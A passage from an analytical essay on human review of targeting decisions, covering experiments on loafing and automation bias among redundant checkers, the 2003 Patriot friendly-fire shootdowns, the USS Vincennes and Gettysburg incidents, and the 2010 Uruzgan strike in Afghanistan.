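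In the two-person crews, the pilot used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when an event needed a response. The co-pilot watched the same displays for problems while working through multiplication exercises. An automated aid signaled when the crew should respond, but it failed to announce six events and gave six other instructions that conflicted with the instruments. The participants knew that the aid was imperfect and that the instruments were always right.

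On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. Crew size had no significant effect on either. If the second person had checked independently and as well as someone working alone, omission errors should have fallen to about 0.6 and commission errors to about 1.8. The experiment had 48 crews of each size, enough to detect reductions that large. It therefore gives better evidence than the 2016 experiment that a second person can prevent far fewer errors than expected from this calculation.

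The reason is less clear, because Skitka and her colleagues did not measure how much each person checked. The co-pilots may have loafed, or the multiplication may have kept them busy. Some may have noticed a problem and not mentioned it. The co-pilots could act only through the pilot, unlike the partners in Berlin, who each had their own controls.

The researchers also tried different instructions. Participants who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand made 2.59 commission errors on average, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary instructions, but no fewer omission errors. Neither telling people that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made a significant difference. A similar prompt beside the button that approves a target might also have little effect.

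### One check after another

In the experiments so far, two people checked at the same time. A list of targets may instead pass from one analyst to the next. The second check is *blind* if the second analyst can't see the first's conclusions, and *open* if she can.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes two experiments that she and Manzey published in 2022, in which two people checked the same items in sequence. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When the checks were blind, neither checker loafed. When they were open, the first checker worked as hard as someone checking alone, but the second, who saw the ratings of a very reliable partner, checked much less. The second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the other task for which they had sole responsibility. Even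 so, pairs found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

For the 2024 experiments, Cymek removed the other tasks. Participants searched for the letter E among visual noise and similar-looking Fs in 320 images that imitated mammograms. The images were blurred, and participants used the mouse to move a small window that sharpened one part at a time. Only 32 images contained an E.

With blind checks, one person working alone found 40 percent of the targets and a pair found 71 percent. The first inspectors found 50 percent on their own and the second inspectors 46 percent, so the pairs came close to the 73 percent expected if the two inspectors' misses were fully independent. The pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over the 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

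Several differences from the chemical plant could explain this success. The inspectors had no other tasks, and each missed so many targets that a second inspector had plenty left to find. Every target was also possible to see, since at least some inspectors found each one.

In the open version, the second inspectors saw marks attributed to their partner but generated by a script. The marks were correct for the first 240 images and then stopped, which left nine unmarked targets in the last 80. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, and raised hardly any false alarms. They found 3.05 of the nine unmarked targets on average, while people working alone found 3.21 of the same nine, a difference that was not significant.

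Pairs in this version found 67 percent of the last nine targets, nearly as many as the blind pairs. But Cymek got this figure by combining the targets found by first inspectors with those found by second inspectors who had never seen the first inspectors' marks. The second inspectors were instead responding to a script that had been perfect for three-quarters of the session, whereas real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets. The experiment therefore can't show how well a real pair would do with open checks.

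The reliability of the first checker seems to affect the second check. Cymek cites an earlier experiment in which people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first checker was highly reliable, but not if that checker was less reliable. A highly reliable first analyst could therefore make the second one careless, much as reliable software does.

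Results from hospitals are mixed. In some of the studies Cymek reviews, two radiologists found slightly more cancers than one, while others showed no difference or a gain outweighed by false alarms. In one comparison, blind readings were marginally better at detection than open readings but produced slightly more false alarms.

### A robot as the first checker

An analyst who reviews a machine's targets is also making an open second check. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this arrangement with 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while the others received boards on which a robot arm called Panda had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot only moved as if it were inspecting the boards, and its marks were scripted. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the session and 19 of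 the 24 in the last quarter.

People working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five defects it missed, while people working alone found 4.23 of them. Yet both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered almost all of its surface. The researchers suggest that those with the robot looked at the defects without taking them in.

A supervisor who relies on activity logs would therefore miss an analyst who plays every video to the end but pays little attention. Planted errors would be a better test because they measure what the analyst notices.

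The evidence is fairly thin because it rests on five defects per person. The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about .07, just above the usual threshold. The experiment also didn't include a human partner, so it can't separate loafing on a teammate from ordinary complacency about a machine. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues define "algorithmic loafing" as mindlessly following a machine's recommendations, a definition that covers both.

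Even a less attentive person was useful here. Assuming people accepted all the robot's correct marks, about 1.7 of the 96 defects got past both robot and human. If people had been as attentive as someone working alone, about 0.8 would have. The drop in attention therefore roughly doubled the number of missed defects, but a person without the robot missed far more, about 20 percent of all defects.

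### How many reviewers to add

If each reviewer independently catches 90 percent of errors, two together catch 99 percent and three catch 99.9 percent. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued against relying on this kind of calculation in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He was writing about proposals after the September 2001 attacks to put more guards at American nuclear sites, and warned that this could reduce security, partly because people who know they have backup may make less effort. Cymek and colleagues cite his illustration, in which this effect lowers each person's reliability by about 15 percent.

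The table applies this to reviewers who would each catch 90 percent of errors alone. Each added reviewer lowers everyone's catch rate by 13.5 percentage points (15 percent of 90).

| Reviewers | Team's rate without loafing | Each person's rate with loafing | Team's rate with loafing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 63% | 94.9% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 49.5% | 93.5% |
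| 5 | 99.999% | 36% | 89.3% |

When reviewers loaf, adding a second one roughly halves the number of missed errors, and adding a third makes almost no further difference. A team of five does slightly worse than one person.

The decline after three reviewers depends on how the loss accumulates. If each new person instead lowers every reviewer's rate by 15 percent of its current value, the team's rate rises to about 96 percent with four reviewers and hardly changes with a fifth. The Berlin experiments tested only pairs, so they don't show which version is more accurate. Both versions suggest that most of the benefit comes from the second person.

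Sagan also argued that having a backup encourages people to take risks. An extract from his article, reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Managers at the company that made its booster rockets first supported delaying the launch because cold weather might stop a rubber seal from working. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal. A commander who knows that four analysts have watched a video might likewise approve a strike that he would have refused on one analyst's word.

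The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding guards could still bring a substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* turned Sagan's arguments into a computer simulation. In the simulation, reduced effort cancelled some of the benefit of adding guards, but security got worse because of failures that disabled the whole system, such as those caused by infiltrators among the guards. Although the simulation shows what follows from its assumptions rather than how real guards behave, it suggests that shared review has a limit even if nobody loafs.

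### When everyone watches the same feed

When reviewers all depend on one camera or one description, a fault there can mislead every one of them. The space shuttle's seals had a similar weakness, because the cold that threatened the first seal also stiffened the second.

Suppose that 5 percent of wrong targets look right to everyone who watches the feed, and that each reviewer independently catches 90 percent of the rest. The shared errors might occur because the camera can't distinguish a child from a crouching adult. One reviewer misses 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 percent of all wrong targets. Two together miss about 6 percent, three miss 5.1 percent and ten miss 5 percent. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, states the same limit for engineered systems: redundancy can't push the total chance of failure below the chance of a failure with a common cause.

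Another source of information would help more than a third reviewer. If two reviewers also had a report from someone near the target, and it exposed half of the errors that the video hides, they would miss about 3.5 percent of wrong targets. Three reviewers with only the video would miss 5.1 percent.

Some shared errors begin with a person or with software. If one analyst types "weapon" into a chat that everyone reads, the others may see a weapon too, even if the video alone would have left them unsure. A wrong label on the screen could have the same effect. Blind checks address this kind of error because the second analyst forms her own view first. To check software blind, she would have to watch the video without the software's labels before comparing her findings with its output. She still could not catch anything the video doesn't show.

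### When reviewers disagree

The Berlin researchers counted a pair as successful if either member found the target. A real team gets that benefit only if it acts when just one member sees a problem. If one analyst reports a child and two report no child, a commander who goes with the majority loses much of the benefit of having three analysts.

Three reviewers who each independently catch 90 percent of wrong targets would together stop 99.9 percent of those attacks if any one of them could stop an attack, but 97.2 percent if two had to agree. The gap is much wider for hard searches. If each reviewer catches only 40 percent, as people working alone did in the letter search, the three would stop 78 percent when one objection is enough and 35 percent when two are needed, which is less than a single reviewer would stop.

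The false alarms in the 2024 experiments suggest that giving every reviewer a veto would also block more justified attacks. Where there is time, one compromise is to let a single objection pause the attack while someone looks again.

### From students to trained crews

Nearly all these experiments used students or other volunteers for sessions of about an hour, or 90 minutes at most. Their partners were usually strangers, and mistakes had no consequences. People tend to loaf more when a task seems unimportant, so an analyst who knows that a mistake could kill a family could be less inclined to leave the work to a colleague.

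Other differences suggest that loafing could be worse in real units. People in a laboratory know that someone is studying them. In Brewer Gillham (2023), *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek calls the laboratory setting the main limitation of the robot experiment and says the question needs testing with skilled workers in real workplaces. Her co-author Linda Onnasch expects motivation to drop much more in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback.

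Skitka mentions a companion experiment at NASA in which pilots in two-person crews also made automation errors. The experiment had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it can't show how much the second pilot helped.

Trained crews also talk to each other, unlike the Berlin participants. Talking lets one person point out what another has missed, but it also makes their judgments less independent. Rank also matters. The Berlin partners were equals, whereas hospital staff interviewed about double-checking medicines, in research Cymek also cites, described a tendency to defer to authority and to neglect the second check under time pressure.

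Finally, a letter is either an E or an F, but a long object in a man's hands may remain ambiguous however long people look. A reviewer who sees something worrying in a strike may have to persuade others who are already confident, sometimes by typed chat from another base, as the image analysts had to in the Uruzgan strike of 2010.

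## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men on board. Unlike the students in the Berlin experiments, the Patriot crews had trained for their task and thought missiles were heading for them. Researchers still disagree about whether the crews trusted their software too much or had no good way to tell that it was wrong.

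### What a Patriot crew could still decide

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several missile launchers and a control station. The crew in the control station sees each object in the air as a "track" on a screen. Either a crew member or the software labels each track as friendly, unknown or hostile, based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and answer to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query. The query is a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A missing answer is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because transponders can fail.

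The battery's firing mode is set separately. The table draws on *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) and *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on air and missile defence systems for more than 35 years by 2017.

| Setting | What the crew decides | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Whether to fire at a track that the software has marked as a threat | The battery does not fire |
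| Automatic | Whether to stop an attack that the software has started | The battery fires |
| Automatic, with launchers on standby | Whether to make a launcher ready | The battery does not fire, but it will once a launcher is ready |

The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Otherwise, Hawley says, automatic mode is close to all or nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

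Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistaken identity is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it therefore told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step. The Army was pleased with the results, and by 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, its guidance to crews made automatic engagement the default.

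### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes its loss, based on an RAF Board of Inquiry that had access to American witnesses.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

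The Patriot software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The Board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Almost everything that might have corrected the label was missing. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. That code would not have helped if the transponder had lost all power, but the Board judged that its absence raised the risk. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and never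 saw the wider air traffic picture. The Board thought that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence, so no one else had to approve the launch. The Board's summary describes the crew as launching the missile but does not give the battery's firing mode. The crew could have stopped the attack by waiting, since the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the target had really been a missile. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

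The American investigation attributed the shootdown more to the aircraft than the British Board did. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports its conclusion that a transponder failure led the Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and that the Patriot crew were not negligent. The British Board listed the transponder as one of eight groups of contributory factors.

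### The Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before a battery fired. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. One of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, had written in his last email home that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported.

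The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives US Central Command's account of White's death. One Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, whose staff also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front reported a missile too, and its crew concluded that they and the troops they were defending were the target. The matching reports made all three groups "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

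Hawley says instead that the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first launcher to become ready fired a missile, which used its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker found White's aircraft while searching for the ballistic missile.

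The two accounts may describe the same order, since telling a battery in automatic mode to ready its launchers amounts to telling it to fire. But they suggest different failures. In Central Command's version, people reviewed a target and wrongly approved it. In Hawley's, the extra step meant to create time for a review set off the launch before anyone had approved a target. A standby setting protects against a hasty launch only if readying a launcher and approving a target are separate steps.

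The second battery's report may also have been weaker evidence than its crew and the command centre thought. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic-missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If both batteries were seeing such a track, the fault itself caused them to agree. The second report should have been given some weight only if neither radar could cause false tracks on the other.

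Someone could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board found that there was enough evidence by then to end the engagement, and it recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Any remedy for the shootdowns that slows the crews down puts some of this protection at risk.

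The Board found three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units did not share a common picture of the sky, which left a battery "very much alone". The Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but crews in Iraq faced nine missiles among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

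With so many friendly flights, a large share of the alarms will be false even if the software is very accurate. Suppose, using an invented error rate, that it wrongly labelled one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. It would then raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. In the actual war, Patriots fired at 11 targets, and two of them, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. A crew who had heard only that the software was extremely reliable could easily have assumed that a missile symbol was almost certainly a missile.

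Some crews had reason to doubt the system. In a CBS report quoted by the AI Incident Database, a journalist embedded with a Patriot battery described operators who saw "spurious targets" labelled as incoming ballistic missiles and wondered whether they were real. The laboratory account of complacency, in which people relax because a machine has always worked, does not fit such a battery very well.

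### Trained to trust the system

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who then led the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the shootdowns. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports his concern about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and an "unwarranted trust in automation". In an email, he described their working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

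The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who led the study. He had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that crews would struggle to oversee automated air defence, and had argued in vain for caution with automatic mode. After the 1991 war, he says, the Army trained its operators less and staffed its crews with less experienced people. It treated supervising the software as an easier job than firing the missiles by hand, but supervisors need to understand the system well enough to know when it is wrong. They also have to regain their grasp of the situation in the minute after a long quiet spell ends.

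Crews spent much of their training drilling set procedures, and the Army certified them on whether they could carry out those procedures. Hawley argues that this made the crews "brittle" like the software, because neither could cope with unusual cases. In practice, a supervised system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic.

He therefore directs his criticism mainly at the Army. He lists the crews' over-reliance on automation as a major contributor to the shootdowns, but also says that they did what the Army had trained them to do. By contrast, people in the 1993 flight simulation grew careless despite a warning that the automation was unreliable.

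### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system for ships, can also identify threats and fire on them without an order, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy leaves more decisions to people. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that does not answer.

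The two services differ less when time is short. Under the same manual, crews who are short of time and cannot get a correct IFF response are to assume that the contact is an enemy. A Navy crew following this rule would also have fired on the Tornado, because its transponder was silent and the crew would have had one minute to decide. Kahn and colleagues compare the two services' manuals and procedures rather than their error rates, so they cannot say how many mistakes the Navy's approach prevents.

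They test the comparison on the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend. The crew decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. Kahn and colleagues add that the system identified it as a civilian aircraft, while Ding mentions only that the system had the correct altitude.

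Investigators at the time blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misread information that does not fit that expectation. Ding gives more weight to the display. It did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, although Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had pressed for such an indicator in the 1970s. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on scratch pads during a battle. They may also have misread the aircraft's decreasing distance as its altitude.

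Another possible cause is a change of track number. The Vincennes had been following the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby ship had entered it under a different number. Aegis may have automatically merged the two records under the other ship's number and, moments later, given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then looked up 4474 to check on the airliner would have received accurate data for the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Ding argues that the system should at least have alerted the crew to the change.

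The evidence is weak for Kahn and colleagues' view that the Vincennes was a case of algorithm aversion, a bias against automation and the opposite of what happened with the Patriot. The crew would have had to see the correct data and reject it, but on either of Ding's explanations they never properly took it in. The Vincennes is evidence that leaving more decisions to people isn't enough to prevent such mistakes. More people took part in identifying the target than in a Patriot battery, and several of them made the same incorrect report.

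A similar shootdown happened on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, mistook two Navy F/A-18s returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both, as Task & Purpose reports. One crew ejected before a missile destroyed their aircraft, and the other aircraft narrowly escaped. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Houthi missiles and drones had repeatedly threatened the ship, but Navy officials still called the incident preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

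### Complacent crews or bad information

In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, criticizes the Patriot crews for trusting the software's classifications over human observations that contradicted them. He does not say which observations he means, and none appears in the British account of the Tornado shootdown.

Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors write it to a fixed specification, and soldiers first try it out when it is almost finished, too late to change the basic design. Testers had already found that a Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it. Pilots also knew about the Patriot's IFF problems, because its radars so often locked on to them. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed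 the battery with a missile, causing no casualties. Ding thinks even experienced operators could not have done much better, because they had so little time and information to overrule the software.

Ding's argument is stronger for the Tornado. The battery's crew do not seem complacent, since they made the one quick check available to them and it agreed with the label. In the 1993 flight simulation, people who looked at the gauges could see the faults, but the Patriot crew would still have seen an anti-radiation missile if they had watched their screen for the whole minute. Knowing how rare real missiles were among all the friendly aircraft could have helped, but their training and missing communications had kept them from using that knowledge.

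The loss of the F/A-18 is harder to judge. The crews had a false track, which supports Ding. But the command centre had a second chance to stop the missile after launch, and the Army board thought the evidence was good enough to justify stopping it. If Hawley is right, the tactical director's order came from a mistake about which mode the batteries were in. That mistake is neither complacency nor automation bias, and a more suspicious director could have made it too.

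The dispute affects what to fix. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with better IFF and a shared air picture. Ding calls greater reliance on operators an "end-of-pipe" solution that leaves them to deal with a badly designed system. Hawley also doubts that people can supervise such systems reliably, however well they are trained. More control would have done little to help the crew that shot down the Tornado, who could already hold fire but lacked a reason to.

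### What has changed since

The quickest change came after White's death, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this approval, so the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

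The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the Board's findings, recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations. The IFF check would probably have caught the downed Tornado's fault, since there was no firm evidence that its transponder had answered any query during the mission.

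Army training has changed less. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army accepted that the Patriot is not always right. It had added oversight to firing decisions and was teaching crews to query the system about its classifications. Trainees practised on incidents like those of 2003. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on to other posts before they became truly proficient.

Hawley wants crews to train on difficult cases so that they learn when to trust the system and when to question it. Rehearsing the shootdowns of 2003 provides some of that training, but it may mainly prepare crews for incidents like the Tornado shootdown. He reports that similar errors still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators met a situation they had never seen.

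## The Uruzgan strike of 2010

On 21 February 2010, two American Army helicopters destroyed three vehicles in an air strike in Uruzgan, a province of southern Afghanistan. People had spotted the vehicles on a dirt road at night, watched them for more than three and a half hours on video from a Predator drone, and concluded that they were carrying Taliban fighters. They chose the target without automation, so the case shows how a group reviews shared video when no software has suggested an answer.

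The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, reports that village elders named 23 dead, while US investigators identified 15 or 16. Most of the passengers were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had long persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. They included students, shopkeepers, men looking for work in Iran and parents taking children to visit relatives.

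Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the Army. In 2011, after a court challenge, the Pentagon released more than 2,000 pages of his file. The release included transcripts of radio and intercom traffic and 57 interviews, but not the drone video or the full chat log. The geographer Derek Gregory used the file to reconstruct the night in a long essay on his blog, Geographical Imaginations, beginning with *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. He questions the common view that the drone crew was mainly to blame.

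### Three vehicles near Khod

At about 3 a.m., a 12-man US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with some 50 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a bomb factory. Their orders barred them from searching before 6:15, so they waited in the dark. As Gregory recounts in *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, they soon picked up radio messages calling on Taliban fighters to gather for an attack.

At 4:54, the crew of an AC-130 gunship circling overhead reported three vehicles five or six kilometres away, driving towards Khod. The team's air controller replied that "those vehicles are bad" but that the team still needed enough evidence to attack. As Holder points out, nothing connected the vehicles to the radio messages except that they were in the same area.

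The gunship's infrared sensors showed trucks full of "hot spots" but not who the passengers were, so its commander suggested that the Predator drone's crew take a look. The controller agreed and asked them to check for weapons.

### What each reviewer could see and say

| Reviewer | What they could see | What they could report, and how |
|---|---|---|
| AC-130 crew, near Khod until 5:34 a.m. | Infrared images too coarse to tell men from women or children | Positions and suspicions, by radio to the controller and the Predator pilot, and over a chat link that often failed |
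| Predator crew, Creech Air Force Base, Nevada | The clearest copy of the drone video | The pilot described the scene to the controller by radio; the intelligence coordinator exchanged chat messages with the screeners |
| Screeners, Hurlburt Field, Florida | A poorer copy of the video, and a digital map | Findings, by chat to the coordinator and to the Kandahar command post; they could not contact the controller or hear what the pilot told him |
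| Ground force commander and air controller, Khod | Their own surroundings, but no drone video or chat | The controller passed the commander's questions and orders to aircraft by radio; the commander reported to Kandahar by satellite |
| Kandahar command post | The drone video on a giant screen, chat and maps | Advice to the commander by satellite, or by chat to the drone crew for the pilot to relay |
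| Bagram command post, one level higher | The drone video on a wall screen | Instructions, by phone to Kandahar |
| Helicopter crews | No drone video, only the vehicles themselves on arrival | Questions and sightings, by radio to the controller |

Everyone who had video depended on the same camera. Its operator usually kept it on the first vehicle, a pickup with only men in the back, while the women and children were in the other two. An officer at Creech compared the view to looking through a "soda-straw". The screeners' supervisor doubled the number of people at every position that night, but the extra people saw the same narrow picture.

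The framing doesn't explain everything the reviewers missed. At about 6:17, the group got out to pray while the sensor operator was scanning them. One survivor said that both men and women got out, but more than an hour later the screeners were still reporting no women.

### From two children to one adolescent

At 5:34, the screeners typed that a man in the back of the pickup had a possible weapon. The pilot immediately passed this to the controller, adding that it was a "possible rifle". The next reports were relayed less smoothly, as Gregory describes in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

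At 5:36, the screeners reported at least one child near an SUV, and at 5:38 they reported two. The intelligence coordinator, who sat in another room according to ZNetwork, read these messages out to the crew. The sensor operator swore and said he doubted that anyone had children out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screeners had not written "possible child", and complained that they were quick to report children but not rifles. At 5:38, he relayed the sighting to the controller as "two possible children".

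The screeners had apparently not used the word "possible". The senior non-commissioned officer in charge of intelligence at Bagram that night later read their messages aloud to McHale's team from a printout, and none contained the word, although the same witness insisted that the sightings had all been "possible". The pilot told McHale that the crew would say "possible" when they were not sure of a screener's report. But he had presented this report as coming from the screeners, so the controller had no way to know that the doubt came from the crew.

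At 5:40, the screeners wrote that a man had helped a child into the back of the SUV. The crew thought they saw a scuffle at the pickup, and the pilot radioed that they had witnessed the "potential use of human shields". Gregory can't tell whether the crew had reinterpreted the screeners' message or were describing something else. The crew did not check with the screeners before the pilot made the radio call.

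At 7:38, the pilot told the controller that the screeners now counted 21 men, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed they were about 12, again without asking the screeners, and the pilot reported "early teens". The screeners then agreed that "adolescents" was right and soon reduced the number of adolescents to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder notes that only the words people used for the scene had changed during those two minutes.

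The controller said he would pass this on to the commander, who later told McHale that some of his own Afghan allies fought at the age of 12. A report of two children had become a report of one adolescent, and both men at Khod thought an adolescent might well be a fighter. A military lawyer at Kandahar drew the opposite conclusion from the same sightings. He reasoned that, because the video was so poor, anyone the screeners could recognise as a child must be quite young.

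### The message that never arrived

Shortly before 7 a.m., two F-15 jets roared over the area, although the commander had asked for helicopters. The vehicles turned west, away from Khod. At 7:08, the controller told the pilot that the vehicles were either trying to outflank his team or avoiding contact.

The lead screener followed the vehicles on her map and saw that they had driven past every road they could have used to attack the team. At 7:10, she typed that they seemed to be "evading the area", and then that they were too far from the American and Afghan troops to be outflanking them. The coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell. Nobody in the crew passed her assessment to the controller. At 7:19, the coordinator suggested to his crewmates that the men in the vehicles might have called off an attack, but he quickly dropped the idea. He didn't mention that a screener thought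 they were leaving.

The pilot told McHale that treating the movement as a possible attack was "the most conservative call", because it was safest for the troops. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, had taken "conservative" to mean not firing. A pilot who thinks only of the danger to his own side has good reason to pass on every sign of a threat and to hold back reassurance until he is certain.

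The lead screener was equally careful, but her concern was making a wrong assessment. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that she was a civilian employed by the contractor SAIC. She told investigators that she had to be completely sure of any assessment because the Air Force could complain to her employer. The crew took such caution for a reluctance to identify weapons. They might instead have concluded that a screener who rarely committed herself deserved attention when she did. She couldn't hear the pilot's radio, so she didn't know that her warning hadn't been passed on beyond Creech, and the strike astonished her team.

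### Two command posts and a late alternative

The officer in charge at Kandahar overnight had been in the job for three weeks and had little training. He watched the video from time to time and acknowledged the commander's reports, but offered no analysis. "I just monitored and saw what happened," he told McHale. The post's three senior officers were all asleep, and he saw no reason to wake them. The mission log has no entries for the two hours after 5:36.

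The commander had asked for air support in case of an attack, but the officers who handled his request described it as coming from troops already in a fight. The helicopter crews took off believing that 35 to 50 Taliban were closing in on the team in trucks with heavy weapons, although nobody had identified a heavy weapon in the vehicles.

A more experienced officer took over at Kandahar at 7:35. He noticed that the vehicles were moving away and fetched the lawyer to review the situation. At 8:20, Colonel Gus Benton, the commander at Bagram, phoned Kandahar and made it clear that he wanted the vehicles attacked. Benton had watched the same video and thought they were still driving towards Khod. He had not looked at a map, and had missed the symbol on the video that showed their direction of travel. After the call, the lawyer told Kandahar's commanding officer that he saw no sign of a hostile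 act or hostile intent, and recommended a show of force instead of a strike. The officers at Kandahar then decided to have Apache helicopters force the vehicles to stop so that troops could search them and question the passengers.

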